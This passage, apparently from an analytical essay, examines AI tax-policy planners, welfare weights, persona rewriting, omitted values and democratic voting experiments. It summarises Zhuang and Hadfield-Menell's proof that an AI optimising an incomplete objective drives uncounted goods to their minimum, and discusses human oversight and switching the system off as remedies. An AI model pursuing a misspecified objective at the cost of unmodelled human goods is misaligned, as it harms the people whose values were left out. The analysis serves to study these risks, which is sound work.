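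Manski points out that a democracy has no outside planner and that its political process need not maximise any welfare function. A conditional result suits such a process better than a single recommendation because it lets voters and legislators compare the policies that follow from different values.

#### Open code and manipulation

Zheng and colleagues also rely on transparency. They released the simulated environment with sample training code and asked two outside reviewers, a law school dean and a project lead at the World Economic Forum, to assess the risks. They want anyone who bases a policy on such simulations to use code that others can inspect and to publish documents describing the ethical issues of the trained tax model.

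The AI Economist paper warns that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of the system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results. The researchers don't think anyone could use the current version to make real tax policy worse.

A lower η in the utility function favours lower taxes, so someone who wanted low taxes on high incomes could easily get that result. They could set η near zero, train the planner honestly, and announce that an AI had compared a billion possibilities and found low taxes best. The code would contain no false statement, and the planner would have optimised the objective it was given.

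Open code helps against this, because a critic can find the value of η and retrain the planner with a different one. But the critic has to know that η affects the value of redistribution, and have the time and computing power to show by how much. It would help more if designers published the results for a range of η values themselves.

Inspection is harder when a language model judges satisfaction. Karten and colleagues also warn of misuse, including policies that favour selected groups, and they record all agents' actions so that outsiders can audit them. An auditor can see from such a record that the simulated entrepreneur's verdict depended on a limit of 25%, but neither the record nor the code explains why the model used that number.

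### Benchmarks from inside the simulation

The circular argument also takes a more technical form when researchers compare a planner with the best result its own simulation allows. Karten and colleagues report several results as percentages of this maximum. In one test, their planner reached 84.9% when its prompt told it both to try new tax rates and to settle on the best it had found. Without the instruction to settle, it reached 63%.

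The percentages show which prompt makes the planner search better, but they are easy to misread as ratings of the policy. In the two-worker economy, the 20% tax reaches 96% of the highest sum of utilities among the four rates, and 92% of the highest utility for the worse-off worker. Both percentages are high, even though the sum is highest with no tax and the worse-off worker's utility is highest with a 40% tax.

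A percentage of the maximum also depends on where the designer sets zero on the utility scale. At a 60% tax, the two workers have a total utility of 80, which is 64% of the maximum of 125. If the designer adds 100 points to each worker's utility at every rate, nobody behaves differently and the ranking of the rates stays the same. But the 60% tax reaches 86% of the maximum (280 out of 325), even though both workers would still be better off at 40%.

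#### A comparison that starts from the answer

An outside benchmark would be more convincing. The Saez tax was one in the one-step economy of Zheng and colleagues, because the formula gave the best tax without any help from the planner, and the planner could have failed to match it.

The "Saez" schedules in the LLM Economist start from the planner's solution. The seven-bracket schedule is an adjusted version of that solution. For the three-bracket schedule, Karten and colleagues did use the Saez formula, but they estimated the elasticity by making small changes around the planner's solution. They acknowledge that the traditional method couldn't have found the best schedule without this starting point.

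A search that starts from the planner's schedule can find a better one nearby but may never reach a very different schedule that is better still. This is a real risk here, because Karten and colleagues describe the planner as climbing a "rugged" landscape of social welfare, where a climber can get stuck on a low peak. They found that the planner comes within 10% to 35% of the Saez result, but that result is only the best schedule they found by searching from the planner's own. The gap between the planner's schedule and the best one overall could be larger.

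A fairer test would start the same search from the US schedule, a flat tax and a few dozen random schedules. If most of the searches ended near the planner's solution, the benchmark would deserve more trust, but it would still test only how well the planner maximises the score.

### Rewriting the people

A planner raises its score by changing the policy, but a designer can also raise it by changing the agents. With language-model agents, the designer can do this by writing a few sentences. Karten and colleagues publish eleven example personas with widely differing attitudes to tax. A 26-year-old retail clerk lives pay cheque to pay cheque and thinks taxes should be low for workers in that position. A 42-year-old city employee is willing to pay more in tax for better roads, schools and public safety.

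Suppose ten workers each get a utility of 100 from income and working hours, and each worker dissatisfied with the tax loses 50. If four are dissatisfied, total utility is 800. A designer could rewrite two of those four so that they approve of public spending and no longer mind the tax. If everyone kept working the same hours, total utility, the simulation's measure of welfare, would rise by 12.5% to 900 with no change in the tax or anyone's income.

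A designer can raise the welfare score without intending to cheat. They might replace a persona because its answers seemed implausible, or generate a new set with a newer language model. In the LLM Economist, teachers stay satisfied over a wide range of working hours, while entrepreneurs become dissatisfied when they work more than 50 hours a week. A new population with more teachers and fewer entrepreneurs could therefore have a higher welfare score before the planner acts.

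Designers can do the same with equations. In Gather-Trade-Build, reducing the labour required to build a house from 2.1 to 1 would raise the utility of every agent that builds. A reader would see that the number had changed, but a persona can change in many small ways, and it's hard to predict from the text which will affect the verdict.

Comparing two policies with the same personas prevents a designer from presenting happier personas as a better policy. The choice of personas can still decide which policy scores higher, because entrepreneurs and teachers will be satisfied with different taxes. Designers could reduce this problem by fixing the personas before they train the planner, then repeating the comparison with several independently written sets. They could also report the utility from income and hours separately from the penalties for dissatisfaction. If only the penalties changed,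 readers would know that the whole gain came from a language model's ratings of the agents' satisfaction, not from their income or free time.

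## Values that were never modelled

A designer can fix the personas in advance, publish results for a range of η values, and still get a misleading score, because the simulation may leave out something that matters. In the AI Economist, the agents' utility depends on coins and labour. Real people also care about their friends, their children and whether the tax office treats them fairly, and a planner trained on coins and labour is not rewarded for protecting any of these.

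### Three kinds of omission

The agents' utility function can omit something people value. Suppose a planner exempts overtime pay from income tax. The agents work longer and their utility rises, because the extra coins outweigh the extra labour. For real people, longer hours may also mean fewer evenings with friends, so the welfare score overstates the exemption's benefit. The simulation probably also overstates how much overtime people will work, since people who value those evenings will turn some down.

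A simulation can leave out people or things entirely. Zheng and colleagues write in their introduction that governments can spend tax revenue on infrastructure and social programmes, but their simulation has no schools, hospitals, children or sick people. When the planner cuts taxes, each agent gets a smaller payment from the revenue, whereas a real government might have to close a clinic.

A value can also be missing because it isn't part of anyone's utility. Rights, fair procedures and desert (the idea that people should get what they have earned) can be such values. Tall people earn more on average, so a government could raise money by taxing height. Suppose the 20-coin worker in the two-worker economy is tall, and the planner takes 37.5 coins from that worker and gives them to the other. Working less doesn't reduce the tax, so both workers keep their untaxed hours, and each ends up with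 a utility of 62.5. The best flat income tax gave the worse-off worker only 39. The height tax equals or beats every flat rate under all five scoring rules compared earlier. Someone who thinks being tall is no reason to owe more would object even if every utility in the calculation were correct.

### What happens to goods that nobody counts

If an AI system's objective leaves out something people value, the system can do more harm as it gets better at pursuing that objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model with one person and one AI system.

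The state of their world is a list of attributes, and the human's utility rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the robot a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the score reaches its maximum. If the score has no maximum, it keeps rising. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot behaves.

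Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. That would increase the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose a planner divides 100 units between two goods, x and y. Their true value is ln x + ln y, but the planner counts only x. An even split has a true value of 7.8. As the planner moves units from y to x, its score rises from 50 to 99.99, while the true value falls to about 0. As it moves the last hundredth of a unit, the true value falls without limit.

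Reaching the floor isn't always so harmful. If the true value were x + y, it would stay at 100 however the planner divided the units. If it were √x + √y, it would fall only from 14.1 to 10.

The second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u to the human form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, maximising any incomplete score eventually pushes the human's utility below u, however low u is. If the condition fails, the robot can maximise some incomplete score while the human's utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

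The condition tends to hold when goods lose value as they become plentiful. At the even split in the example, another unit of either good adds about 0.02 to the true value. When x is 99.99 and y is 0.01, x adds about 0.01 per unit and y adds 100, so a planner that trades y for x gives up ten thousand times as much value as it gains.

Harm of this kind can follow a period of real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers count only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (numbers invented here) and cannot fall below zero. The true value starts at 16, rises to 20 as the system evens out the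 attributes, then falls to about 14 as diversity and wellbeing reach zero. A designer who checked only the first part of the run would conclude that counting two attributes works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculation, the true value ended lower than it started whichever two attributes the designers counted.

#### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a well-designed score is then a gain in true value. If the planner starts with 40 units of x, 20 of y and 40 unused, it can raise x to 80 and leave y at 20, which raises the true value from 6.7 to 7.4. But the robot has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

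The other remedy is for the human to look at the world at regular intervals and change the robot's score or switch it off. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before the human can react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to increase the ones in its score.

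With such a robot, the human should count the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. If x is at 90 and y is at 10, a unit of y is worth nine times as much as a unit of x, so the human tells the robot to raise y. At 50 each, they are worth the same, and the human switches the robot off. This works as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the human's reactions. When there are many attributes, the two remedies can be combined. The human counts only the most and least valuable attributes in each round and the robot holds the rest constant, which leads to the best possible state.

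The human in this model can see every attribute, including those missing from the score. A designer reviewing a run of Gather-Trade-Build couldn't notice friendships declining, because the simulation doesn't contain any. To use the second remedy, the designer would have to simulate friendship without scoring it, or watch what a policy does to real people.

### How far the theorems apply to taxes

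The robot in the model can eventually reach any possible state that raises its score. Zheng and colleagues' planner sets seven tax rates, and the agents decide everything else. The planner can therefore reduce an omitted good only as far as the agents' reactions to tax allow. The theorems also assume that counted and omitted goods compete for the same resources, but some omitted goods, such as health, often improve when people have more money.

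The two-worker economy can show both effects. Suppose each worker has children, who aren't part of the simulation. In one version, the children lose 3 points for every hour their parent works. In the other, they gain 0.1 points for every coin their household has.

| Tax rate | Sum of the workers' utilities | Sum if work hours harm children | Sum if household money helps children |
|---|---|---|---|
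| 0% | 125 | 80 | 150 |
| 20% | 120 | 84 | 140 |
| 40% | 105 | 78 | 120 |
| 60% | 80 | 62 | 90 |

If working hours harm the children, the best tax rate moves from 0% to 20%. A planner that ignores the children chooses the wrong rate, but the loss is 4 points out of 84, much smaller than in the example with x and y. The loss is limited because even untaxed workers limit their own hours, and the planner can't make them work longer. If household money helps the children, leaving them out doesn't change the best rate.

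The theorems are a better guide for planners with more direct control. The planner for the two Beijing communities chooses what to build on each plot, and its score counts only the kinds of places residents named. A plot with a clinic can't also be a playground, so counted and omitted uses compete for the same land. A planner that searched hard enough for the highest score would have no reason to leave a plot for anything nobody named.

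Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also has only one human, and they leave combining several people's preferences to later work. The model therefore doesn't directly cover a score that leaves out whole groups of people, such as children.

### What people value besides money and leisure

To find out which omissions matter most, researchers can ask people to choose between lives that differ in several ways. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, collected 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics. In December 2011, they surveyed US adults online and based their main analysis on 4,608 of them, leaving out anyone who finished in under eight minutes. The sample was varied but had a higher share of married, white and college-educated people than the country as a whole.

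Each question described two options that would differ in two to six aspects over the next four years. For example, one might bring slightly better health and the other a much stronger sense of purpose. Some questions were about a personal decision and others about a national vote. Benjamin and colleagues used the answers to estimate a weight for each aspect. A weight of 0.46 means that switching an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other moves the average answer by 46% of the scale.

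| Aspect | Weight in personal choices | Weight in policy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of oneself and one's family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Quality of family relationships | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A life that is meaningful and has value | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Satisfaction with one's life | 0.31 | 0.18 |
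| Enough time and money for what matters most | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Material standard of living | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | not asked | 0.39 |
| Equality of opportunity | not asked | 0.24 |
| People getting the rewards and punishments they deserve | not asked | 0.23 |
| Average income in the nation | not asked | 0.17 |
| Equality of income | not asked | 0.16 |

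Money and time matter to these respondents, mostly as security and as a means to other things. The material standard of living ranked 98th of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of question. In the policy questions, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the highest weight. Equality of opportunity also had more weight than equality of income, which is the listed aspect closest to what equality times productivity measures.

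The exact weights deserve less trust than the general pattern. The choices were hypothetical, and people may have expressed the preferences they would like to have. Social status received a weight of −0.06 and power over others −0.09, although much other evidence suggests that people value status highly. A "much higher" standard of living and "much higher" family happiness also have no common unit. The weights describe small changes from people's current lives, so respondents who couldn't pay for food might well have ranked living standards near the top.

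Groups also disagreed about what a policy should achieve. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives. People getting what they deserve ranked 5th among men and 75th among women. A designer who added the missing values to a score would therefore have to decide whose ranking to use.

#### Fairness in views of tax

Fairness matters a great deal in opinions about tax. *Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2021) surveyed large representative US samples about how they thought income and estate taxes work. Support for the taxes was most closely related to people's views on the benefits of redistribution, the fairness of inequality and taxation, and government. Efficiency concerns, including the worry that taxes discourage work, played a smaller part. The Saez formula depends heavily on how much taxes discourage work, through the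 elasticity of income.

These are correlations, so people may partly choose their fairness arguments to fit what they already think of a tax. The results also concern what people support, which can differ from what makes their lives go well.

Economists call a tax that depends on a fixed trait, such as height, a "tag". Standard theory favours tags because nobody can avoid them by working less. The United States redistributes a lot of income but rejects tags based on height, gender or race. *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?* (Weinzierl, 2012) explains this by combining the utilitarian goal with the old principle of equal sacrifice, which holds that taxes should reduce everyone's utility by the same amount. A height tax violates this principle because it takes more from the taller of two people with equal earnings.

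In Weinzierl's calibrated simulations, a government with both goals redistributes substantially and rejects those three tags, but still gives special treatment to blind people, as US policy does. A utilitarian goal alone doesn't produce this combination. The evidence is indirect, since a country could also reject a height tax because of discrimination law or because nobody wants to measure taxpayers.

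### Should anything except wellbeing count?

A welfarist can accept all this evidence and still hold that fairness belongs in a welfare score only to the extent that it affects people's wellbeing. Amartya Sen disagreed in his 1979 article *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, arguing that moral judgements may need information beyond utilities. Benjamin and colleagues take their definition of welfarism from that article.

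One of his examples from that period runs roughly as follows, with numbers invented here. A hungry person has a utility of 3 and a well-fed person has 12. If a tax moves some food from the well-fed person to the hungry one, their utilities become 8 and 9. Suppose instead that the food stays where it is, but the hungry person is a sadist and the government lets him torture the well-fed one. Their utilities again become 8 and 9. A welfarist has to call the two policies equally good, because every utility is the same, and a utilitarian has to prefer both to doing nothing. A planner whose reward depends only on utilities would also receive the same reward for the tax as for the torture.

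The best-known argument on the other side comes from the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who proved in 2001 that giving fairness any independent weight can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose a tax office can choose whether to hold a hearing before it fines people, and two taxpayers have a utility of 50 each either way. A planner that values fair procedure adds 1 point for the hearing and prefers it by 101 to 100. Now suppose that skipping the hearing saves money, and the government gives the taxpayers enough of the savings to raise each one's utility by 0.4. Both taxpayers now prefer no hearing, but the planner still chooses the hearing, by 101 to 100.8.

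The same argument applies to any score that depends on something besides utilities, provided that the score never jumps when circumstances change slightly and that everyone benefits from a little more of some good. A designer can avoid the result by using fairness only to break ties, when each person is equally well off under either policy, but fairness would then almost never affect a decision.

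Sen had already questioned whether the Pareto principle should always prevail. In 1970, he imagined a prude and a lewd man with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the prude doesn't read the book and the lewd man does. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead. A planner that followed the Pareto principle would therefore override a choice that most people think each man should make for himself.

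Kaplow and Shavell's proof is sound, and it shows that anyone who values fairness for its own sake must sometimes accept a policy that leaves everyone worse off. In the example, holding hearings leaves each person 0.4 points worse off, which many people would accept for a legal system that hears the accused. Inverse-income weights can also violate the Pareto principle, but they do so as a side effect of a formula, while a designer who adds a point for hearings at least knows what the loss is for.

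Kaplow and Shavell also allow people's taste for fairness to count. If the taxpayers value a hearing, it raises their utility, and leaving it out of the model is like leaving out any other good they value. Whether hearings are protected then depends on how much people mind not having them, and those who have never had a hearing may not expect one.

#### People content with deprivation

Sen's other main objection was that people who live with lasting hardship often adjust their wishes to what seems possible. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. A woman who has never had a chance to study or earn her own money may sincerely say that she is satisfied. A score based on her satisfaction would rise little if she were given those chances. If a resentful millionaire were less satisfied than she was, someone following the score might help him instead.

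The objection applies strongly to satisfaction reported by language models. A model playing a persona who has accepted a hard life will probably report acceptance, so a planner will gain nothing by improving that life. An isoelastic utility function is less vulnerable because it ignores what the person thinks, so a poor agent gains the most from an extra coin, however resigned its persona might have been.

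A welfarist can answer that adaptive preferences show only that satisfaction is a poor measure of wellbeing, and that wellbeing could instead depend on what people would want if they were well informed and had real alternatives. This saves welfarism, but it makes wellbeing much harder to measure, and somebody has to judge whose contentment to discount. A monk who owns almost nothing may be as satisfied as a woman who never had a choice. Sen preferred to look at what people are able to do and be, which separates the two cases because the monk could have lived differently.

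### Adding the missing values

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, adding a term for a missing good to the utility function still leaves any other omitted good at risk. If the true value also includes a third good, z, a planner that counts only x and y will divide the units between them and reduce z to zero. One added term can be enough when the planner controls only tax rates. In the version of the two-worker economy where long hours harm children, the planner finds the right rate once that harm is added to the score.

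A friendship term would change the planner's choices only if something in the simulation affected friendship. The designer would have to decide how many evenings with friends an hour of overtime takes away and how many coins an evening is worth. Including people the simulation leaves out, such as the sick, would take more than a new term. A planner can't learn what a hospital is worth from a world where nobody falls ill, so the designer would have to add illness, treatment and spending on both.

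Terms can also overlap. Health, freedom from pain and satisfaction with life share some content, so adding all three counts that content more than once. Benjamin and colleagues propose testing for overlap by asking people how much they would give up for an increase in one aspect, for an increase in another, and for both increases together. If the amount for both is smaller than the sum of the two separate amounts, the aspects overlap.

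A satisfaction report may not replace a list of what people value, even though a person can take everything into account in one answer. Respondents in the study by Benjamin and colleagues gave satisfaction with life a lower weight than health or family relationships, and in policy choices it ranked 53rd of the 108 shared aspects. A language model's report can also draw only on its prompt and what the model invents. It can't cover children who aren't in the simulation, and the agents' satisfaction doesn't show that a policy respects anyone's rights. Adding a satisfaction term to utility also risks double counting, as with the entrepreneur in the LLM Economist.

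A designer can protect rights and equal treatment by restricting what the planner may do, instead of rewarding it for respecting them. Zheng and colleagues already have such a rule, since every agent faces the same tax schedule. Whether or not they meant it as a safeguard, it rules out a height tax, however high that tax would score. The designer can calculate how much such a rule lowers the score. In the two-worker economy, banning the height tax lowers the best result for the worse-off worker from 62.5 to 39 among the policies considered here. People can then argue about whether equal treatment is worth that loss.

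## Taking preferences and weights from real people

Whether designers add a missing value to the score or protect it with a rule, they still have to decide how much it matters. They could use data about real people to make some of these decisions. Researchers have tried to infer utilities from people's behaviour and welfare weights from existing policies. They have also let people vote on policies, and have proposed letting simulated agents vote on the score.

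### Inferring preferences from working hours

An economist can study how people weigh money against free time by looking at how much they work under the current tax. In a 2014 paper on income, leisure and tax policy, Manski asked what we can learn from this if we assume only that people prefer more money and more free time. A person's current hours sometimes let us rule out some choices they might make under a new tax, and sometimes don't, depending on the two tax schedules and on what those hours are.

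Suppose an economist observes the two-worker economy at a 20% tax without knowing the workers' utility function. The 10-coin worker works 4 hours and ends up with 52 coins. The government now proposes a 40% tax and guarantees each worker a payment of 30 coins. If this worker still worked 4 hours, they would have 54 coins and be better off than before. Working 6 hours would leave them with 66 coins, but they could have had 68 coins for 6 hours under the old tax and preferred to work 4. So they won't choose 6 hours now. The same reasoning rules out 5 hours or more, but anything from 0 to just under 5 remains possible.

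The 20-coin worker's usual hours don't show how long this worker would work under the tax. Eight hours of work would now bring 126 coins instead of 148, so the old choice is no longer available. The worker might cut back because an hour pays less, or work longer to make up the lost income. If nobody can work more than 12 hours, the tax could raise anything from nothing to almost 116 coins, so it may not cover the promised payments, which cost 60.

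Economists can narrow the range of possible preferences by adding assumptions. Manski considers assuming that groups who face different taxes have the same mix of preferences, or restricting what that mix can look like. He finds that this generally still leaves a range, a situation called partial identification. The predictions of tax revenue and welfare are then ranges too, and it may be impossible to tell which of several taxes is best.

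Designers of simulations usually avoid the problem by choosing a formula, but then the formula determines the answer. Suppose the economist assumes that each worker's utility is money minus effort. Effort could be the square of the hours worked, as before, which gives an elasticity of 1. It could also be a sixth of the cube of the hours for the 10-coin worker and a twelfth for the 20-coin worker, which gives an elasticity of 0.5. Both versions predict the 4 and 8 hours that the economist observed.

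| Tax rate | Utility of the worse-off worker, elasticity 1 | Utility of the worse-off worker, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 29.8 |
| 20% | 36 | 41.3 |
| 40% | 39 | 48.5 |
| 60% | 34 | 50.0 |

A planner that maximises the worse-off worker's utility would choose 40% in the first case and 60% in the second. Observing the workers at a second tax rate would show which version is right, but only if nothing else in their lives had changed.

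Estimates of the optimal rate for real taxes vary just as widely, from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the elasticity that economists assume (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025, *Deep mechanism design*). Machine-learning methods that reconstruct people's utilities from their behaviour have a similar weakness. People rarely try strategies far from their usual ones, so the data contain little information about how they would value the results.

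### Inferring weights from existing policy

Even complete knowledge of people's choices wouldn't tell a designer how much each person should count. Public-finance economists sometimes take these weights from the tax system itself, by using the Saez formula in reverse. Instead of choosing welfare weights and calculating the best tax, they start with the existing tax and calculate the weights that would make it the best one. This is the inverse-optimum method. Rearranging the formula gives

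G(z) = 1 − a(z)·e(z)·τ(z) / (1 − τ(z))

where G(z) is again the average weight of people who earn more than z. Suppose the tax rate at some income is 48% and a is 2. With an elasticity of 0.4, G is about 0.26, so the government seems to value a dollar for people above that income at about a quarter of a dollar for the average person. With an elasticity of 0.2, G is 0.63. With 0.87, it is −0.61, which would mean that society gains when these people lose money, even if nobody else receives it. The weights therefore inherit all the uncertainty about how people respond to tax.

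The method also assumes that the government chose the best tax for its values, but a tax can result from lobbying, compromise or a mistaken forecast. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that policymakers may put special interests or their own re-election ahead of the public. If an industry lobbied successfully for a tax break, the weights from the inverse-optimum method would imply that society values the industry owners' money especially highly. A planner that used those weights would have a reason to keep the tax break.

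A designer could avoid treating current policy as correct by using the weights that people prefer, which Capozza and Srinivasan found to be more progressive than those in US policy.

### Weighing deaths against GDP

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) applied the inverse-optimum idea to a policy AI. It extended the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic. The agents are the governments of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., and each chooses one of ten levels of restrictions. The planner is the federal government, which decides how much to pay residents directly, up to about $55 per person per day.

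Real data determine much of how this world works. The researchers used records of deaths, unemployment and restrictions from 2020 to estimate how restrictions affect infections and jobs in each state. But the simulation has no individual residents with utilities of their own. Each government's welfare score is

F = αH + (1 − α)E

The health index H rises as deaths fall, and the economic index E rises with output, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The researchers scaled both indices so that a state with the fewest restrictions gets H = 0 and E = 1, and a state with the most gets H = 1 and E = 0. The weight α sets how much health counts relative to the economy.

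#### How they set α

Trott and colleagues chose the α that would make each government's actual policy in 2020 the best one. They ran the simulation with the actual restrictions, the fewest and the most, which gave three combinations of health and economy. They then assumed that the best available combinations lie on the curve E = (1 − H)^x, and chose x so that the curve passed through the result of the actual policy. The slope of the curve at that point shows how much of E a government would have to give up for a little more H. If the government's choice was the best one, this must equal the relative value it places on health:

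α / (1 − α) = x·E / (1 − H)

In an invented example, a state's actual policy results in H = 0.6 and E = 0.7. The curve passes through this point when x is about 0.39, and the formula gives an α of 0.41. Another state has a governor who cares more about health but imposes restrictions too late because the state lacks tests. Its results are H = 0.4 and E = 0.8, which give an α of 0.37. Anyone using the method would mistake the shortage of tests for a lower concern for health.

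The designers still decided what counts toward welfare (deaths and output), how quickly output loses value, and what shape the curve has. They also set α using data from governments' decisions, so α reflects what residents wanted only to the extent that their governments did.

#### What the planner found

In the simulation, the learned policies imposed stricter rules at the start of the pandemic than the actual policies did, and relaxed them sooner. Deaths were considerably lower, and unemployment was higher on average. Federal welfare rose by 4.7%, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 state-level jurisdictions. The federal planner paid out only $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality, which helps explain why many states did worse.

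These gains conflict with how the researchers set the weights. They calculated α by assuming that each government had made the best available choice. If the learned policies really are better, that assumption was wrong, and α may not describe what the governments valued.

α can be defended as a way to make the comparison between learned and real policies fair, but that doesn't justify using it to decide what a government should do next. Trott and colleagues say they chose α to make the policies easier to compare, and a win under weights chosen to favour past policy is more impressive than a win under the designers' own. They agree that anyone who uses such a system in future should specify the priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

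The results also depend heavily on α. Quadrupling the federal government's relative priority on health raised the planner's average payments from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. A policymaker who accepted the rest of the simulation could justify either figure by changing α.

The simulation only partly matched the real pandemic. On 2021 data, which the researchers hadn't used for fitting, it explained 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% in deaths. It had a single variant of the virus, and infections couldn't cross state lines. The learned policies still did better than the actual ones in most tests where the researchers changed how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions.

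Trott and colleagues don't endorse using their policies. Their employer, Salesforce, commissioned a human-rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation gives its results a "veneer of precision and objectivity" and that officials could adjust the parameters until they got the outcome they wanted. *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* explains that Salesforce therefore left interactive controls out of its public demonstration. Anyone who wants the code has to identify themselves, state their purpose and accept a code of conduct. These restrictions make misuse harder, but they also make it harder for outside critics to test other values of α.

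### Letting people vote on policies

Inferring values from past policy can't reveal whether people would prefer a new one. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what people prefer by letting them experience two policies and vote for one.

Their investment game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Everyone decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. The planner tries to find the rule that wins the most votes.

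The researchers compared the planner's rule with three other rules. If the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each contribute all 4 of theirs, the fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2.

| Rule | What determines a player's share | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since all shares are equal | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
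| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so contributions decline over the rounds. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player contributes less when the others are much poorer.

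#### From human players to simulated voters

Training a planner takes far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues first built simulated players. They collected games from over 4,000 participants and trained neural networks to predict how much each person would contribute next. They also looked for what predicted people's votes. The best predictor was a player's payout from the fund divided by the coins they started each round with. The probability that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B is

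P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4·(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the sums of this ratio over the ten rounds under each rule. The planner learned to maximise the expected number of votes from these simulated players. Koster and colleagues then tested its rule on new participants. Each vote raised the chance of playing the final rounds, for real money, under the chosen rule, so people had no reason to vote against their preference.

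| Rival to the planner's rule | Votes cast | Share for the planner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule from a planner trained on rational players | 736 | 57% |
| People paid £2 for each vote they won | 244 | 63% |

The paper lists 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, fewer than the votes it counts, so the vote counts are safer to use. The planner's rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it gives players almost nothing unless they contribute about half of their coins. It didn't win when the other players had far fewer coins than the richer one. In that case it got 47% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

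The fourth comparison is the best evidence that human data improve a planner. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on simulated rational players, which tried to earn as much as possible. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner paid almost everything to the three poorer ones. The richer human players then stopped contributing, and the groups earned less overall. When everyone started with the same amount, the two planners' rules were about equally popular, so the rational players seem to have been an adequate model of people there.

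#### What a vote leaves out

Voting removes the need to compare people's utilities, because each person gets one vote however much they gain or lose. It can therefore favour a rule that helps three players slightly and hurts the fourth a great deal. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins a round and the other three have 2 each. A new rule would pay each poorer player 2 coins more over the whole game and the richer player 50 coins less. By the formula above, each poorer player would vote for it with a probability of 80%, and the richer player almost certainly wouldn't. The rule would win about 60% of the votes, and a larger loss for the richer player would barely change the result.

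In the investment game, the richer player has some protection because the others need that player's contributions. A minority with nothing the majority needs would have less protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" but consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They suggest changing the planner's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. Someone would then have to decide how much protection to give, which is the same kind of decision as choosing welfare weights.

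The designers also chose the game, the rival rules and the voters, who were users of two crowdsourcing websites in the UK and the US. Tacchetti and colleagues have since described a method, HCMD-zero, that needs no hand-written rival rules. It starts with a random rule. People play under two versions of the rule and vote between them, and the researchers use the results to train simulated players and then a better rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rivals that people had designed. The researchers still decide who votes and how to count the votes.

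It would also be hard to apply to a national tax. Participants could try two rules within half an hour, but citizens would need years to experience two tax systems. Simulated voters would have to judge tax policies unlike any that the people they imitate have lived under. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox, because a planner needs a good model of people to find a better policy, but the data for that model come from people living under a different policy.

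### From votes back to a written score

A later study by the same team, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), kept the simulated players but dropped the votes. It trained a planner to maximise the total amount that players keep over the whole game. The paper presents this as an advance because the planner aims at the group's actual long-term welfare. But the designers now choose what to maximise, and human data only determine how the simulated players behave. Adding up earnings also counts a coin equally for every player, however much each has.

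In this game, the planner hands out resources from a common pool of 200 units. Four players each decide how much to return and how much to keep. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed its starting size. If players return too little, the pool runs out and the game ends.

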